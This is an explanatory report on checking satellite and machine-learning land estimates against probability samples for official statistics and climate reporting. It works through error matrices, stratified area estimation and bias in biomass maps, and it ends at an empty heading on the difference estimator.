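# Verifying AI-Produced Measurements in Official Statistics and International Commitments

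## From model prediction to reported figure

Governments publish many figures about land, such as the hectares of forest in a country, the rice its farmers harvest and the carbon dioxide released by clearing forest. Nearly all of these figures used to come from field surveyors, farm questionnaires and forest plots. Statistical offices and environment agencies now also use satellite images, often with machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from labelled examples and analysts apply it to places nobody has visited. Some of the resulting estimates are used in national accounts, climate treaty reports and agreements that pay a country for keeping its forest standing. Verifying such an estimate means using evidence that does not depend on the model to establish how far the estimate may be from the truth and in which direction.

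### From image to hectares

Suppose a country wants to report how much forest it lost last year. A satellite records how much sunlight or radar energy comes back from each small square of ground, called a pixel. A pixel ten metres on a side covers a hundredth of a hectare. The recording contains only brightness values, so analysts also collect training labels, which are locations where a person, on the ground or looking at a detailed photograph, has decided whether the land is forest, newly cleared or something else. They fit a model that predicts the label from the brightness values, then run it on every pixel in the country to produce a map.

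Pixel counting estimates the area of a class by multiplying its number of pixels by the area of each pixel. If a map shows one million 10-metre pixels of new clearing, the estimate is 10,000 hectares. The model predicts the probability that each pixel was cleared. People choose the images, supply the labels, decide how tall and dense trees must be to count as forest, and set the probability above which a pixel counts as cleared. Each of these choices affects the total.

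### From hectares to tonnes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also writes the methods for greenhouse gas inventories, which are national tallies of emissions and removals. The basic method in the IPCC (2008) primer multiplies two numbers. Activity data measure how much of an activity took place, such as litres of fuel burned or hectares cleared. An emission factor gives the emissions per unit of that activity. If each cleared hectare held 120 tonnes of carbon, and all of it reached the air, the country reports

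10,000 ha × 120 t of carbon per ha × 44/12 = 4,400,000 t of CO₂.

The fraction converts carbon to carbon dioxide, since a carbon atom weighs 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule 44. Each hectare therefore represents 440 tonnes of CO₂. Errors also compound, so if the area and the carbon density are each 10% too low, the emissions figure is 19% too low.

Payments often depend on a smaller number than the total. Under REDD+, the United Nations framework for reducing forest emissions in developing countries, payments are based on the difference between a year's emissions and a reference level, a benchmark of past or expected emissions. Suppose the country actually cleared 11,000 hectares, its benchmark is 12,500 hectares a year, and a donor pays an illustrative five dollars a tonne. The map shows only 10,000 hectares because it misses one clearing in eleven.

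| | Reference level (Mt CO₂) | Reported year (Mt CO₂) | Reduction (Mt CO₂) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True areas | 5.50 | 4.84 | 0.66 | $3.3 million |
| Map misses 1 in 11 in the reported year only | 5.50 | 4.40 | 1.10 | $5.5 million |
| Map misses 1 in 11 in both periods | 5.00 | 4.40 | 0.60 | $3.0 million |

A 9% error in one year's area raises the payment by two thirds, while the same error in both periods lowers it by 9%. Similarly, the IPCC (2001) guidance, relying on an analysis of the British inventory, put the uncertainty of a developed country's total emissions at around 20% for a single year but only a few percent for the trend. The trend is less uncertain because a method that errs in one direction this year will probably err in the same direction next year, but this helps only if the method stays the same.

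### Bias, standard error and the IPCC rule

In practice nobody knows the values in the "true" row of that table, so analysts check maps against reference data: field measurements, or careful human readings of detailed images, which they treat as the best available truth. Reference data can also be disputed. Paulussen (2026), in *Generalising Earth Observation AI-ML pipelines for European statistics*, reported a trial around Copenhagen of a French deep-learning model that assigns land cover from aerial photographs. The map agreed with 99.6% of 993 points that people had classified by eye from images. Its agreement with the European Union's land survey, LUCAS, was 73.9% for the 2018 data and 64.8% for the 2022 data. Paulussen suggests the differences may come from differing class definitions, features that a surveyor can see but a photograph cannot show, and the gap between the 2024 photographs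 and the older surveys. People who classify points from the same kind of photograph as the model may also make the same mistakes, so the 99.6% probably overstates the map's accuracy.

Reference data cost money, so analysts collect them at a sample of locations. In a probability sample, a known random procedure picks the locations, and every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Analysts can then scale up from the sample to the country without relying on the model. For example, if reference readings find clearing at 11 of 1,000 random locations in one million hectares of forest, or 1.1%, the estimated cleared area is 11,000 hectares.

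Another random sample might have included 8 clearings, or 15. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.011 × 0.989 / 1,000), about 0.0033 of the forest, or 3,300 hectares. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 4,500 to 17,500 hectares. If analysts repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true area.

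Bias is a separate problem, an error in the same direction every time. A map that misses small clearings will underestimate the cleared area however many pixels it has. The sample in the example is unbiased but noisy, and the map's 10,000 hectares is well within its interval. Even with ten times as many locations, the interval would be roughly 9,000 to 13,000 hectares, still too wide to reveal that the map misses 1,000 hectares. Statisticians therefore use the sample to estimate and correct the map's errors, usually starting from an error matrix, a table that compares the map's classes with the reference classes.

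The IPCC's accuracy rule covers both bias and uncertainty. Inventories should contain "neither over nor underestimates so far as can be judged", and compilers should reduce uncertainty as far as practicable. The IPCC explained that even an uncertain estimate should be free of any bias that its compilers could have identified and removed. The IPCC (2019) glossary keeps this definition of good practice and notes that the size of a bias is usually unknown. The rule sets no ceiling on uncertainty, so a country with a wide interval can comply. A country that reports an exact-looking pixel count may not comply if a modest sample would have shown that the count was biased. The phrase "so far as can be judged" also leaves a gap in the rule, because a compiler who collects no reference data has little basis for judging bias.

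### Who relies on the figure, and what binds them

Official statistics are not binding by themselves, but ministers rely on them heavily. RRI's *The Potential Rice Production for April–June 2026* (2026) reported the rice estimates that Statistics Indonesia announced in May 2026 alongside the agriculture minister's position that the country is self-sufficient, which the minister defined as importing no more than 10% of its staple food needs. An estimate that is a few percent too high could decide whether a country passes such a test.

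A government can also adopt a measured area by decree, as Indonesia's land ministry did in May 2024 when it fixed the national paddy area at 7,384,341 hectares. BPS Sumatera Selatan's *Luas Panen dan Produksi Padi di Provinsi Sumatera Selatan 2025 (Angka Tetap)* (2026), a release from the statistics agency's South Sumatra office, reports that government mappers separated paddy from other land on very high-resolution satellite images and ministry staff rechecked the result in the field. The release does not mention machine learning in that process.

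Ecosystem accounts are a newer use for model predictions. They record the extent and condition of a country's ecosystems, the services these provide and sometimes a monetary value. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the standard for them, SEEA Ecosystem Accounting, in March 2021. According to the European Space Agency's *Official Statistics* page, at least 34 countries have implemented it. The standard gives countries a common method but does not itself oblige them to compile accounts.

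Countries have treaty duties on how they compile and report greenhouse gas inventories, but the Paris Agreement does not legally oblige them to achieve the emissions targets they set themselves. Parties to the UN climate convention agreed to compile, update and publish inventories by comparable methods. Parties to the Paris Agreement now submit an inventory in a biennial transparency report, which expert teams review. Under the reporting rules that the IPCC reproduces, developed countries "shall use" the 2006 inventory guidelines.

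For REDD+, the binding terms are usually in the agreement with the payer, which sets the price and conditions. Figures reported for one purpose are also reused for others. The data collection chapter of IPCC (2019) advises inventory compilers to use existing statistical organisations and official data wherever possible, so an error in a crop map can pass from farm statistics into a treaty report.

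### How far the practice has gone

*Earth observation for land representation* (Cima, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026) provides the first global count of satellite use in land reporting. It reviews countries' submissions on land use and forestry, including the first biennial transparency reports, and finds that 75 of 195 Parties explicitly report using Earth observation, meaning satellite and similar remote data. Some of the other 120 may use images without reporting it. The 75 is not a count of countries using machine learning, because outlining forest by hand on a satellite image also counts as Earth observation. Global products, such as ready-made world land cover maps, appear in 14% of the submissions assessed, but this share of documents does not convert into a number of countries.

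According to Cima and colleagues, uptake of global products is low because the products are inadequate and hard for inventory compilers to use. Melo (2023) had already urged map developers to work with the people who compile inventories. IUSS Pavia, an institute behind the survey, also calls for better documentation of methods and uncertainty in its summary, *New ISPRA–IUSS study in Journal Climate Policy* (2026). Countries may also not need a world map, since the IPCC glossary accepts well-designed sample-based and survey-based methods as well as complete maps, even for its most spatially detailed approach to land data.

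Statistical offices can use "operational" in several senses. *Monitoring crop area and condition for statistical purposes using satellite data* (Slesiński and Kotulak, 2026) describes an operational Polish system that classifies 37 crop species from radar and optical images with standard machine-learning algorithms, but it does not specify which published figures the system supplies. A European project has tried to move such models between countries. Its members considered 25 models and took two forward, one of them Polish. In one trial the Polish approach correctly sorted 97.5% of parcels into spring crops, winter crops and winter rapeseed, but it could not support a classification into some 300 crop types. Paulussen concluded that nobody had yet conclusively demonstrated a production model that works in any country.

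Indonesia has gone further with testing, but its official rice figure still comes from field observations. Every month enumerators observe nine points in each of 31,313 fixed squares, 281,817 points in all, and send in photographs by phone. According to the BPS Sumatera Selatan release, the survey put the province's 2025 harvest at 636,316 hectares, and multiplying that area by a yield from a separate survey gave 3.63 million tonnes of dried grain. As in the inventory formula, an area is multiplied by a rate, so an error in the area produces the same percentage error in the tonnage.

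In *Refining Agricultural Official Statistics Through Mixed Methods*, Marsuhandi, Firmansyah and colleagues (2026) run a model alongside the enumerators' work and use the enumerators' observations as labels. The model takes radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites, because radar works through Indonesia's persistent cloud. XGBoost, an algorithm that builds many decision trees in sequence, predicts the growth stage of the rice. A further step corrects implausible sequences, such as a field that jumps from bare soil to harvest. The team then totals the predictions by district and province.

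This correction raised accuracy from 91% to 97% on the team's test data and from 60% to 75% across all the survey's points nationwide. Accuracy was higher on the test data because the team had removed odd observations and added synthetic examples of rare classes before splitting off the test data, which therefore resembled the training data more closely than the nationwide data. Nationwide, accuracy was highest in Papua and Maluku and lower across much of Java, where farmers grow a large share of the country's rice in complicated rotations.

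Totals can still be accurate if errors cancel. *Leveraging Earth Observation for the Modernization of Agricultural Statistics* (2026), a conference poster, reports strong agreement between the model's harvest areas and the survey's from March 2023 to August 2025, with over- or underestimates in some periods. That is encouraging, but the survey also supplied the model's labels, so it is not a fully independent check. The poster calls the survey the official reference and does not propose replacing it immediately. Tonkin and Pramana, statisticians at the UN's Asia-Pacific commission and at Statistics Indonesia, write that Indonesia has an "operational" satellite workflow for monitoring rice, but the official announcement in May 2026 cited the field survey, so the model's use for the headline figure is still a test.

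The Australian Bureau of Statistics now takes its crop areas mostly from satellite maps, and tonnages from the levies that growers pay on sales. It announced in *Modernising ABS agricultural statistics* (2023) that it had ended its agricultural census and its main annual farm survey, whose response rate had fallen to 68% against a target of 80%. One supplier of the maps, Digital Agriculture Services, told Spatial Source (*Imagery and analytics show pasture use shift*) that it maps paddocks with machine learning, satellite images and ground data.

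In the method note to the June 2026 release of *Australian Agriculture* (2026), the Australian Bureau of Statistics acknowledges that it assumes the maps are correct on crop type and area and does not measure their errors. Before switching to the new sources, the bureau compared trial estimates from them with its surveys, and most fell within the surveys' 95% confidence intervals. It no longer runs the farm survey, so it cannot repeat that check on new harvests. The maps also affect tonnage figures, because when levy records imply an implausibly high yield for a district's mapped cropland, the bureau moves some of the tonnage to nearby cropping areas.

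## Estimating land area from a classified map

The Australian bureau takes its crop areas straight from maps, in effect counting pixels, so its totals contain errors that it has not measured. A map of forest loss marks some standing forest as cleared, and these false positives add hectares to the total. It also misses some real clearings, which lowers the total. The pixel count is correct only if the false hectares equal the missed ones, and the usual way of making a map does nothing to make them equal. If analysts raise the probability above which a pixel counts as cleared, false positives fall and missed clearings rise, so the national total depends partly on a threshold that they may have chosen for other reasons. Olofsson (2025), a NASA scientist, writes in the handbook chapter *Accuracy and Area Estimation* that it is possible but highly unlikely that the errors cancel, and warns against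 assuming that they do.

A map with high overall accuracy can still give a poor estimate of land change, because change is usually rare. Olofsson gives the example of a region where 98% of the land is stable forest and 2% has lost its trees. A map that labels every pixel as forest is 98% accurate, but its estimate of forest loss is zero. When most of the land is unchanged, even a small error rate in that class can also cause a large error in the estimated area of change. If a map shows 980,000 hectares as unchanged and 1% of that land has lost its forest, the map has missed 9,800 hectares of loss.

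### The error matrix

Suppose a region covers 1,000,000 hectares and a map shows forest loss on 20,000 of them. Analysts draw 100 random points from the mapped loss and 400 from everywhere else, then examine detailed images of each point. They find loss at 80 of the 100 points and at 4 of the 400.

The raw counts overstate the map's detection rate. The analysts found loss at 84 points, and the map showed loss at 80 of them, or 95%. But they sampled the mapped loss much more densely than the rest of the region, so each point in the mapped loss represents 200 hectares and each point elsewhere represents 2,450. An error matrix for this sample should therefore contain areas, or shares of the total area, instead of counts of points.

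| Hectares | Reference data: loss | Reference data: no loss | Map total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map: loss | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Map: no loss | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Reference total | 25,800 | 974,200 | 1,000,000 |

Overall accuracy is the share of the region that the map labels correctly, here 986,200 of 1,000,000 hectares, or 98.6%. User's accuracy is the share of the land mapped as a class that belongs to that class. For forest loss it is 16,000 of 20,000 hectares, or 80%. Producer's accuracy is the share of the real area of a class that the map captures, which for forest loss is 16,000 of 25,800 hectares, or 62%. Machine-learning researchers call user's accuracy "precision" and producer's accuracy "recall".

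Both class accuracies have the same numerator, the 16,000 hectares of loss that the map has right. It follows that

reference area = mapped area × user's accuracy ÷ producer's accuracy,

which gives 20,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.62, or about 25,800 hectares. The pixel count is right whenever the two accuracies are equal, and that can happen on a poor map. If both were 50%, the total would be exact even though half of the mapped loss was in the wrong place.

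### From sample points to hectares

The calculation behind the table uses the stratified estimator. A stratum is a part of the region that analysts sample separately. Here there are two, the area mapped as loss and everything else. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) is probably the best-known guidance on the method. It recommends stratified random sampling because it lets analysts put enough points into a class that covers little land. More recent guidelines for map-makers, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), still recommend stratified random sampling as a general-purpose design.

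The estimate takes three steps. Analysts work out each stratum's share of the region (its weight, W), which is 0.02 for the mapped loss and 0.98 for the rest. They then find the proportion of sample points with loss in each stratum (p), which is 80/100 and 4/400. Finally they multiply each proportion by its weight and add the results:

share of region with loss = (0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0160 + 0.0098 = 0.0258.

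Multiplying by 1,000,000 hectares gives 25,800 hectares, the total of the "loss" column in the table.

The standard error combines the sampling noise from each stratum, where n is the number of points in it:

standard error = √ [ sum over strata of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1) ].

The mapped loss contributes 0.02² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 99, or 0.0000006, to the variance. The rest of the region contributes 0.98² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 399, or 0.0000238. The standard error is the square root of their sum, which is 0.00495 of the region, or 4,950 hectares. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 25,800 ± 9,700 hectares, or roughly 16,100 to 35,500.

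The map's labels enter this calculation only through the weights, and the proportions come from the reference data. For this reason, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025), in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, a protocol for the committee that coordinates the world's Earth-observing space agencies, discourage the common term "bias-adjusted" estimate, which suggests that analysts start with the map's total and correct it. Analysts could estimate the area without a map by placing 500 points at random over the whole region. With the same true share of loss, the interval would be about ±13,900 hectares, so stratifying by the map narrows the interval as much as adding roughly 500 points would. If the map had been useless, the interval would have been wider but the method would still have been unbiased. The method is an example of design-based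 inference, whose validity comes from the random draw of locations. Model-based inference does not need a probability sample, but its estimates can be biased if its statistical model is wrong.

Olofsson's chapter also correctly describes the estimate as the mapped area plus the missed area minus the false positives, but the formula printed for its two-class example swaps the two error terms. Anyone who copied that formula would calculate 20,000 + 4,000 − 9,800, or 14,200 hectares, and would report that the map overstates forest loss when the sample indicates that the map understates it.

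A map can understate the area of one class and overstate that of another. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a map showing 18,000 hectares of deforestation and 13,500 hectares of forest gain, which they check with 641 sample points. The stratified estimates are 21,158 ± 6,158 hectares of deforestation and 11,686 ± 3,756 hectares of gain. The net loss is therefore 4,500 hectares on the map but about 9,500 in the sample-based estimates. Neither map total looks badly wrong on its own, and both lie within the sample's intervals.

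The protection depends on how analysts choose the sample. If they pick only points close to roads, or drop places where cloud hides the ground, some land has no chance of selection and the formulas no longer apply to it. Reusing the model's training labels as the check is also a mistake, and both sets of guidance recommend a separate sample.

### Four missed points

In the example, 97% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the 400 points outside the mapped loss, because four of them showed loss. Each of those four adds 2,450 hectares to the estimate. Another random draw could easily have contained two such points, giving 20,900 hectares, or six, giving 30,700. The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes in the reference data. An interpreter who wrongly recorded loss at one stable point in a hundred would produce about four such points even if there were no loss outside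 the mapped area.

The table compares ways to increase effort or allocate the same effort differently. It assumes that the proportions of loss stay the same. The buffer is a third stratum of 49,000 hectares surrounding the mapped loss.

| Points in mapped loss | Points in buffer | Points elsewhere | Estimate (ha) | 95% interval (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 400 | 25,800 | ±9,700 |
| 400 | none | 400 | 25,800 | ±9,600 |
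| 100 | none | 1,600 | 25,800 | ±5,000 |
| 100 | 100 (20 show loss) | 300 (none shows loss) | 25,800 | ±4,200 |
| 100 | 100 (20 show loss) | 300 (1 shows loss) | 28,900 | ±7,400 |

Adding 300 points to the mapped-loss stratum barely narrows the interval, because that stratum contributes little of the uncertainty. Adding points elsewhere helps more, but cutting the interval to 10% of the estimate would take about 8,750 of them. Tyukavina and colleagues similarly report that, when sampling without strata, analysts need 3,233 points to estimate a class that covers 3% of the land with a standard error of a tenth of its area. The size of the country barely matters, because precision depends on the number of points and hardly at all on the fraction of the land they cover.

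Splitting the sample differently between the same two strata would not help much either. The split that minimises the interval for the area puts about 38 of the 500 points in the mapped loss, but it narrows the interval only to ±9,300 hectares. It would also leave too few points in the mapped loss to measure user's accuracy well. As a compromise, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 points for each rare class, with the rest split in proportion to area.

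A buffer stratum works because missed clearings are usually near detected ones, often at the edge of the same clearing. In the fourth row of the table, all the missed loss lies in the buffer, so each missed point represents 490 hectares instead of 2,450. The same 500 readings then give an interval less than half as wide. In *Quantifying uncertainty in area and regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, Lu, Bates and Wang (2024) used a map of the Brazilian Amazon with seven strata, one of them a buffer, and obtained a narrower interval for deforestation than they did from reference data alone.

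In the last row, a single cleared point outside the buffer represents 3,100 hectares and undoes more than half of the improvement. The fourth row is too optimistic, because the formula treats a stratum with no observed loss as if it certainly had none. If 1% of the land outside the buffer (9,300 hectares) had been cleared, 300 random points would still miss all of it about one time in twenty. Tyukavina and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend a different kind of interval when a sample contains no errors. *Improved area estimation technique based on the stratification of forest*, a conference abstract, describes buffers as "useful, but not always successful". It proposes drawing strata from a continuous map of the probability of change, so that analysts can concentrate points wherever the model's predictions are uncertain, not only near mapped clearings.

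These few points can determine whether a country gets paid. If the region's forest loss fell by a fifth the following year, to about 20,600 hectares, and analysts repeated the survey with a new sample of the same size, the two estimates would be too noisy to show any change. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an obstacle for countries with a lot of intact forest and little clearing, because missed change can leave them without statistically valid evidence that deforestation fell, and so prevent payments.

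### How far real maps have been out

A recent map of South America shows the same pattern on a continental scale. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning model trained on radar and optical images to find coffee, oil palm, fruit trees and similar crops at a resolution of ten metres. The team checked the map against an independent validation dataset, using probability sampling. Overall accuracy was 99.6%, but this means little because tree crops cover less than 1% of the continent, so a map showing none at all would score above 99%. User's accuracy was 83% and producer's accuracy 66%. Dividing user's accuracy by producer's accuracy gives 1.26, which matches the ratio the team found between sample-based and mapped area. The corrected total was 10.99 million hectares, which implies that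 the uncorrected map showed roughly 8.7 million.

The team had also tested the model in the usual machine-learning way, on labelled examples held back from training, where it scored 92.1% for precision and 87.0% for recall. These scores imply a correction of only 6%. The held-back examples came from the same collection of existing crop maps and land cover datasets as the training labels, so they probably resembled the training data more closely than a random sample of land in South America would. Correcting the mapped area with the test scores would have recovered less than a quarter of the missing land.

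Jiang and colleagues estimated the factor of 1.26 in countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5% of the land, then used it to scale up the mapped areas of the other countries, where the crops were too scarce for a stable estimate. This assumes that the map underestimates tree crops by the same proportion in both groups, which may not hold. If the map wrongly marks the same small fraction of land without tree crops everywhere, false positives will make up a larger share of the mapped area where tree crops are scarce, and 1.26 will be too high.

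Lu and colleagues cite a larger gap for dryland forests. People who classified high-resolution images found a global area 40% to 47% above earlier estimates from satellite maps. Unless the studies defined forest differently, the maps had missed far more forest than they had wrongly added. Lu and colleagues also cite a comparison of two widely used maps of forest cover in Mexico that differ significantly. At least one must be wrong, but comparing them cannot show which one, or by how much. Close agreement would not have shown that the maps were accurate, because maps made from similar images can share the same errors.

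### The same correction for survey records

Statistical offices also face this problem outside satellite imagery, for example when a program assigns survey records to occupations based on people's descriptions of their jobs. Adding up the program's labels is equivalent to counting pixels. To correct the total, the office has trained staff code a random sample of records by hand and compares their labels with the program's.

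Suppose the program recognises 80% of care workers and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as care workers. If care workers are 20% of the records, the program labels 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 of them as care workers, which is also 20%. The errors cancel exactly. If the true share then rises to 30%, the program's share rises only to 27.5%, and the cancellation has gone although the program has not changed. The office can recover the truth by working backwards:

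true share = (program's share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)
= (0.275 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30.

In the first year, 80% of the records labelled as care workers were correct, and 5% of the remaining records were care workers whom the program had missed. Both rates depend on how common care workers are, so if the office applied them to the second year, it would publish 25.6% instead of 30%. The detection rate and false-positive rate in the formula above do not have this dependence, because each measures how often the program labels people of a given true category as care workers.

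These rates can still drift. New job titles appear, the questionnaire changes, or the office switches from interviewers to a web form and gets shorter answers. Suppose the detection rate falls from 80% to 70% while care workers remain at 20% of the records. The program's share falls to 18%, and the formula with last year's rates turns this into 17.3%. The office would report a fall of 2.7 percentage points, larger than the 2-point fall in the raw labels, although the true share had not changed. More records would not help, since the error is in the rates. The office can correct this by coding a new random selection by hand in each period, or at least often enough to detect the change.

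Land estimates have the same weakness if analysts apply one year's error matrix to the next year's map. The stratified estimator avoids this weakness when the sample covers the same region and period as the published total.

### When a pixel count is good enough

Tyukavina and colleagues do not set an accuracy threshold for pixel counting because it would depend on the use. A forest patrol can tolerate missed clearings but needs few false positives, to avoid trips to places where nothing happened. Analysts who use the map to stratify a sample need few missed clearings, even if that means more false positives, because missed clearings widen the confidence interval. For a published total, a pixel count is acceptable if an independent probability sample, covering the same region and period as the total, shows that user's and producer's accuracy for the class are both high and nearly equal. Agreement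 between repeated runs of a model is no substitute for this sample, because all the runs can share the same bias.

An office that has such a sample can calculate the stratified estimate with almost no extra work, so it has little reason to publish the raw count. The main exception is a table that has to match a map, as in ecosystem accounts, although a Norwegian test of extent accounts for Oslo estimated areas from a sample. An office can also make the map agree with the sample by adjusting the probability threshold until the pixel count equals the sample-based area. Research teams have done this for wetlands in the Congo, forest loss in Indonesia and soybeans in the United States. The errors then balance across the region, but they may not balance in any single province, and the map needs fitting again when the next year's images arrive.

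A slightly biased map is sometimes closer to the true area than an unbiased estimate with an interval of ±9,700 hectares. In the worked example, the map's 20,000 hectares lies inside the interval, so the sample does not prove that the map undercounts. If the map's true bias were well below the standard error of 4,950 hectares, the pixel count would usually be the closer figure. But showing that the bias is so small would require reference data from a larger sample than the one in the example. Reporting the pixel count is also hard to reconcile with the IPCC's rule on bias, because the sample's best estimate is that the map undercounts by 5,800 hectares. The Australian bureau's comparison with its old farm surveys was reasonable evidence that its errors were tolerable in the years the comparison covered, but those years are a shrinking share of the record.

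## Estimating carbon stocks from a model and a random sample

A sample-based area estimate corrects only one of the two factors in the emissions calculation. The other is the carbon on each hectare (120 tonnes in the earlier example), which satellites cannot measure directly. Analysts predict it from what satellites do record, such as canopy colour, canopy height and the strength of a radar echo. They usually predict aboveground biomass, the dry mass of living trees above the soil, in tonnes per hectare (t/ha). Roughly half of that mass is carbon, so 120 tonnes of carbon corresponds to about 240 tonnes of biomass. People can often see in a detailed photograph that a hectare has lost its trees, but they cannot determine its biomass that way, so the reference data for carbon have to come from the ground.

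### From tree trunks to a biomass map

Field crews measure the diameter, and often the height, of the trees on a plot. An allometric equation, which researchers fit to trees they have felled and weighed, converts these measurements into mass. Adding up the masses and dividing by the plot's area gives biomass per hectare. Felling and weighing trees is slow, so few equations exist, and analysts apply them far from where the original trees grew. Papucci, Valbuena and colleagues (2026), in *A review of forest biomass assessments based on remote sensing*, warn that an equation from moist tropical forest is probably unreliable in dry forest, where trees differ in shape and wood density. Inventories also differ in plot size and in the smallest tree they include.

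Some of these errors shrink as more plots are sampled. Hudak, Bakken and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative evaluation of forest aboveground biomass density map products in Oregon*, note that errors in a plot's recorded position average out over a large area, but errors in the allometric equation may not. If the equation underestimates mass by 10%, the estimate for every plot is 10% too low, and a random sample of plots cannot reveal the error.

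The next step is to link the field plots to measurements from the air and from space. Lidar measures tree height, which is closely related to biomass, by timing the return of laser pulses from the canopy and the ground. Lidar flown on aircraft is accurate but expensive. NASA's GEDI instrument on the International Space Station samples circles about 25 metres across, spaced about 60 metres apart along its track, and covers only latitudes between 51.6° north and south. Because these circles rarely coincide with field plots, the GEDI team simulated the instrument's signal from airborne lidar surveys that did overlap plots, and fitted its biomass models to the simulated signals. On steep ground, the returns from slope and canopy can mix, which makes trees look taller than they are.

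The biomass map from the European Space Agency's Climate Change Initiative (CCI) relies mainly on radar, which covers the whole globe. According to *On the NASA GEDI and ESA CCI biomass maps* (Hunka, Santoro and colleagues, 2023), the CCI team calibrated the map with national and regional averages from published inventories, not with individual plots.

A radar echo strengthens as biomass rises, then levels off, an effect called signal saturation. Papucci and colleagues put saturation at 50 to 70 t/ha for C-band radar, which has a wavelength of a few centimetres, and at 100 to 150 t/ha for the longer L-band. Optical images have a similar limit, because a closed canopy hides the wood beneath it, and models that use only optical images usually fit poorly. Two forests of 200 and 350 t/ha may therefore produce almost the same sensor readings, and a model can at best predict an average for all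 forests with those readings.

Mapmakers often join several models in a chain. Zachmann, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating national forest inventory, airborne lidar, and satellite imagery for wall-to-wall mapping*, describe one such chain from Vibrant Planet, an American company that sells forest-planning software. A first model, trained on 148,262 subplots of the US forest inventory, predicts biomass from canopy cover, tree height, elevation and region. The team applied it to airborne lidar to make detailed maps, then trained a second model to reproduce those maps from Sentinel-2 satellite images at ten-metre resolution. Any bias in the first model therefore passes into the second. The company reports that its map saturates at a higher biomass than comparable products, and it checked the map against field plots in the Pacific Northwest. Those plots came from three agencies with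 different protocols and are not a probability sample of the contiguous United States, which the map covers.

### Unbiased and biased at the same time

Suppose a forest has a mean biomass of 150 t/ha, and a model predicts the biomass of each stand (a patch of fairly uniform forest) with an R² of 0.6, meaning that the predictions account for 60% of the variation between stands. The model is unbiased in the sense that, at every predicted value, the true average biomass of the stands equals the prediction. Of the stands predicted to hold 240 t/ha, for example, some hold 300 and others 180, but their true average is 240.

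The result changes if they group the stands by true biomass instead. The average prediction for stands whose true biomass is Y is

average prediction = mean + R² × (Y − mean).

For stands that truly hold 300 t/ha, the formula gives 150 + 0.6 × 150, or 240 t/ha, and for stands that hold 50 t/ha it gives 90 t/ha. The formula holds because the slope of predictions against true values is their covariance divided by the variance of the true values. The errors of a fitted regression are uncorrelated with its predictions, so that covariance equals the variance of the predictions. The slope is therefore the ratio of the two variances, which is R².

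Now suppose loggers take half of the trees from a stand of 300 t/ha, leaving 150. With the same model in both years, the map shows on average a fall from 240 to 150. The true loss is 150 t/ha, or 275 tonnes of CO₂ per hectare, and the map shows 90 t/ha, or 165 tonnes of CO₂. A better model narrows the gap, and a worse one widens it:

| R² of the model | Average prediction for a stand at 50 t/ha | Average prediction for a stand at 300 t/ha | Mapped loss when a stand falls from 300 to 150 t/ha |
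|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 285 | 135 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 240 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 110 | 210 | 60 |

In *Why ecosystem characteristics predicted from remotely sensed data are unbiased and biased*, Ståhl, Gobakken and colleagues (2024) trace the contradiction to two definitions of bias. Model-based inference treats the true biomass of a stand as random, as if the real forest were one draw from many that could have grown on the same land. The prediction errors average to zero over all those possible forests, so the model has no model-bias. Design-based inference treats the forest as fixed. A stand that holds 300 t/ha this year will probably hold about that much next year, and each new map will again put it near 240. Ståhl and colleagues call this error design-bias. To demonstrate it, they simulated drawing 500,000 random samples of 50 units from one fixed forest and refitted the model each time. Averaged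 over all the samples, the estimates were too high for low-biomass units and too low for high-biomass ones.

*Forest biomass retrieval approaches from earth observation in different biomes* compared regional maps that used different methods in different kinds of forest. All of the maps overestimated biomass in the low-biomass classes, by up to 63 t/ha, and underestimated it in the high-biomass classes, by up to 85 t/ha.

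For a national total, the map's underestimates in dense forest and overestimates in sparse woodland largely cancel, provided that the model has the right form and its training plots cover every type of forest. They do not cancel for part of a country. Multiplying the cleared area by the mapped biomass will therefore understate emissions if farmers mostly clear dense forest and overstate them if they mostly clear sparse woodland. The map is also most likely to be too low in old, dense forest, which matters most for conservation.

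### Taking the trend out of a map

The simplest remedy comes from chemists, who faced a similar problem with laboratory instruments. In classical calibration, analysts fit a line that gives the average prediction for each true value, then use that line to estimate the true value from a prediction. In the example the line is 60 + 0.6 × Y, so a prediction of 240 becomes (240 − 60) ÷ 0.6, or 300.

The correction removes the trend but also magnifies noise, because it divides every departure from the mean by 0.6. If true biomass has a standard deviation of 80 t/ha, the typical error for a single stand rises from about 51 to about 65 t/ha. Ståhl and colleagues therefore suggest leaving predictions uncalibrated when the aim is to minimize error at individual places, and considering calibration when a map has to show how much biomass actually varies or when planners need to find the densest stands.

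Ekström, Axelsson and Ståhl (2026), in *New and established regression techniques to address design-bias trends in fixed populations*, tested several ways of removing the trend, including a new one called MAVGAR, which groups the errors, averages them within each group, and chooses the model that makes the absolute values of those averages as small as possible. MAVGAR and classical calibration had the least bias when the input was airborne laser data or aerial photographs, and their overall accuracy was good or reasonably good. No method gave estimates with low bias from optical satellite images, probably because the signal is weak. If R² were 0.2, classical calibration would multiply every departure from the mean by five, including the noise. The methods therefore worked worst on the kind of data that most countries can get free of charge.

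### The difference estimator

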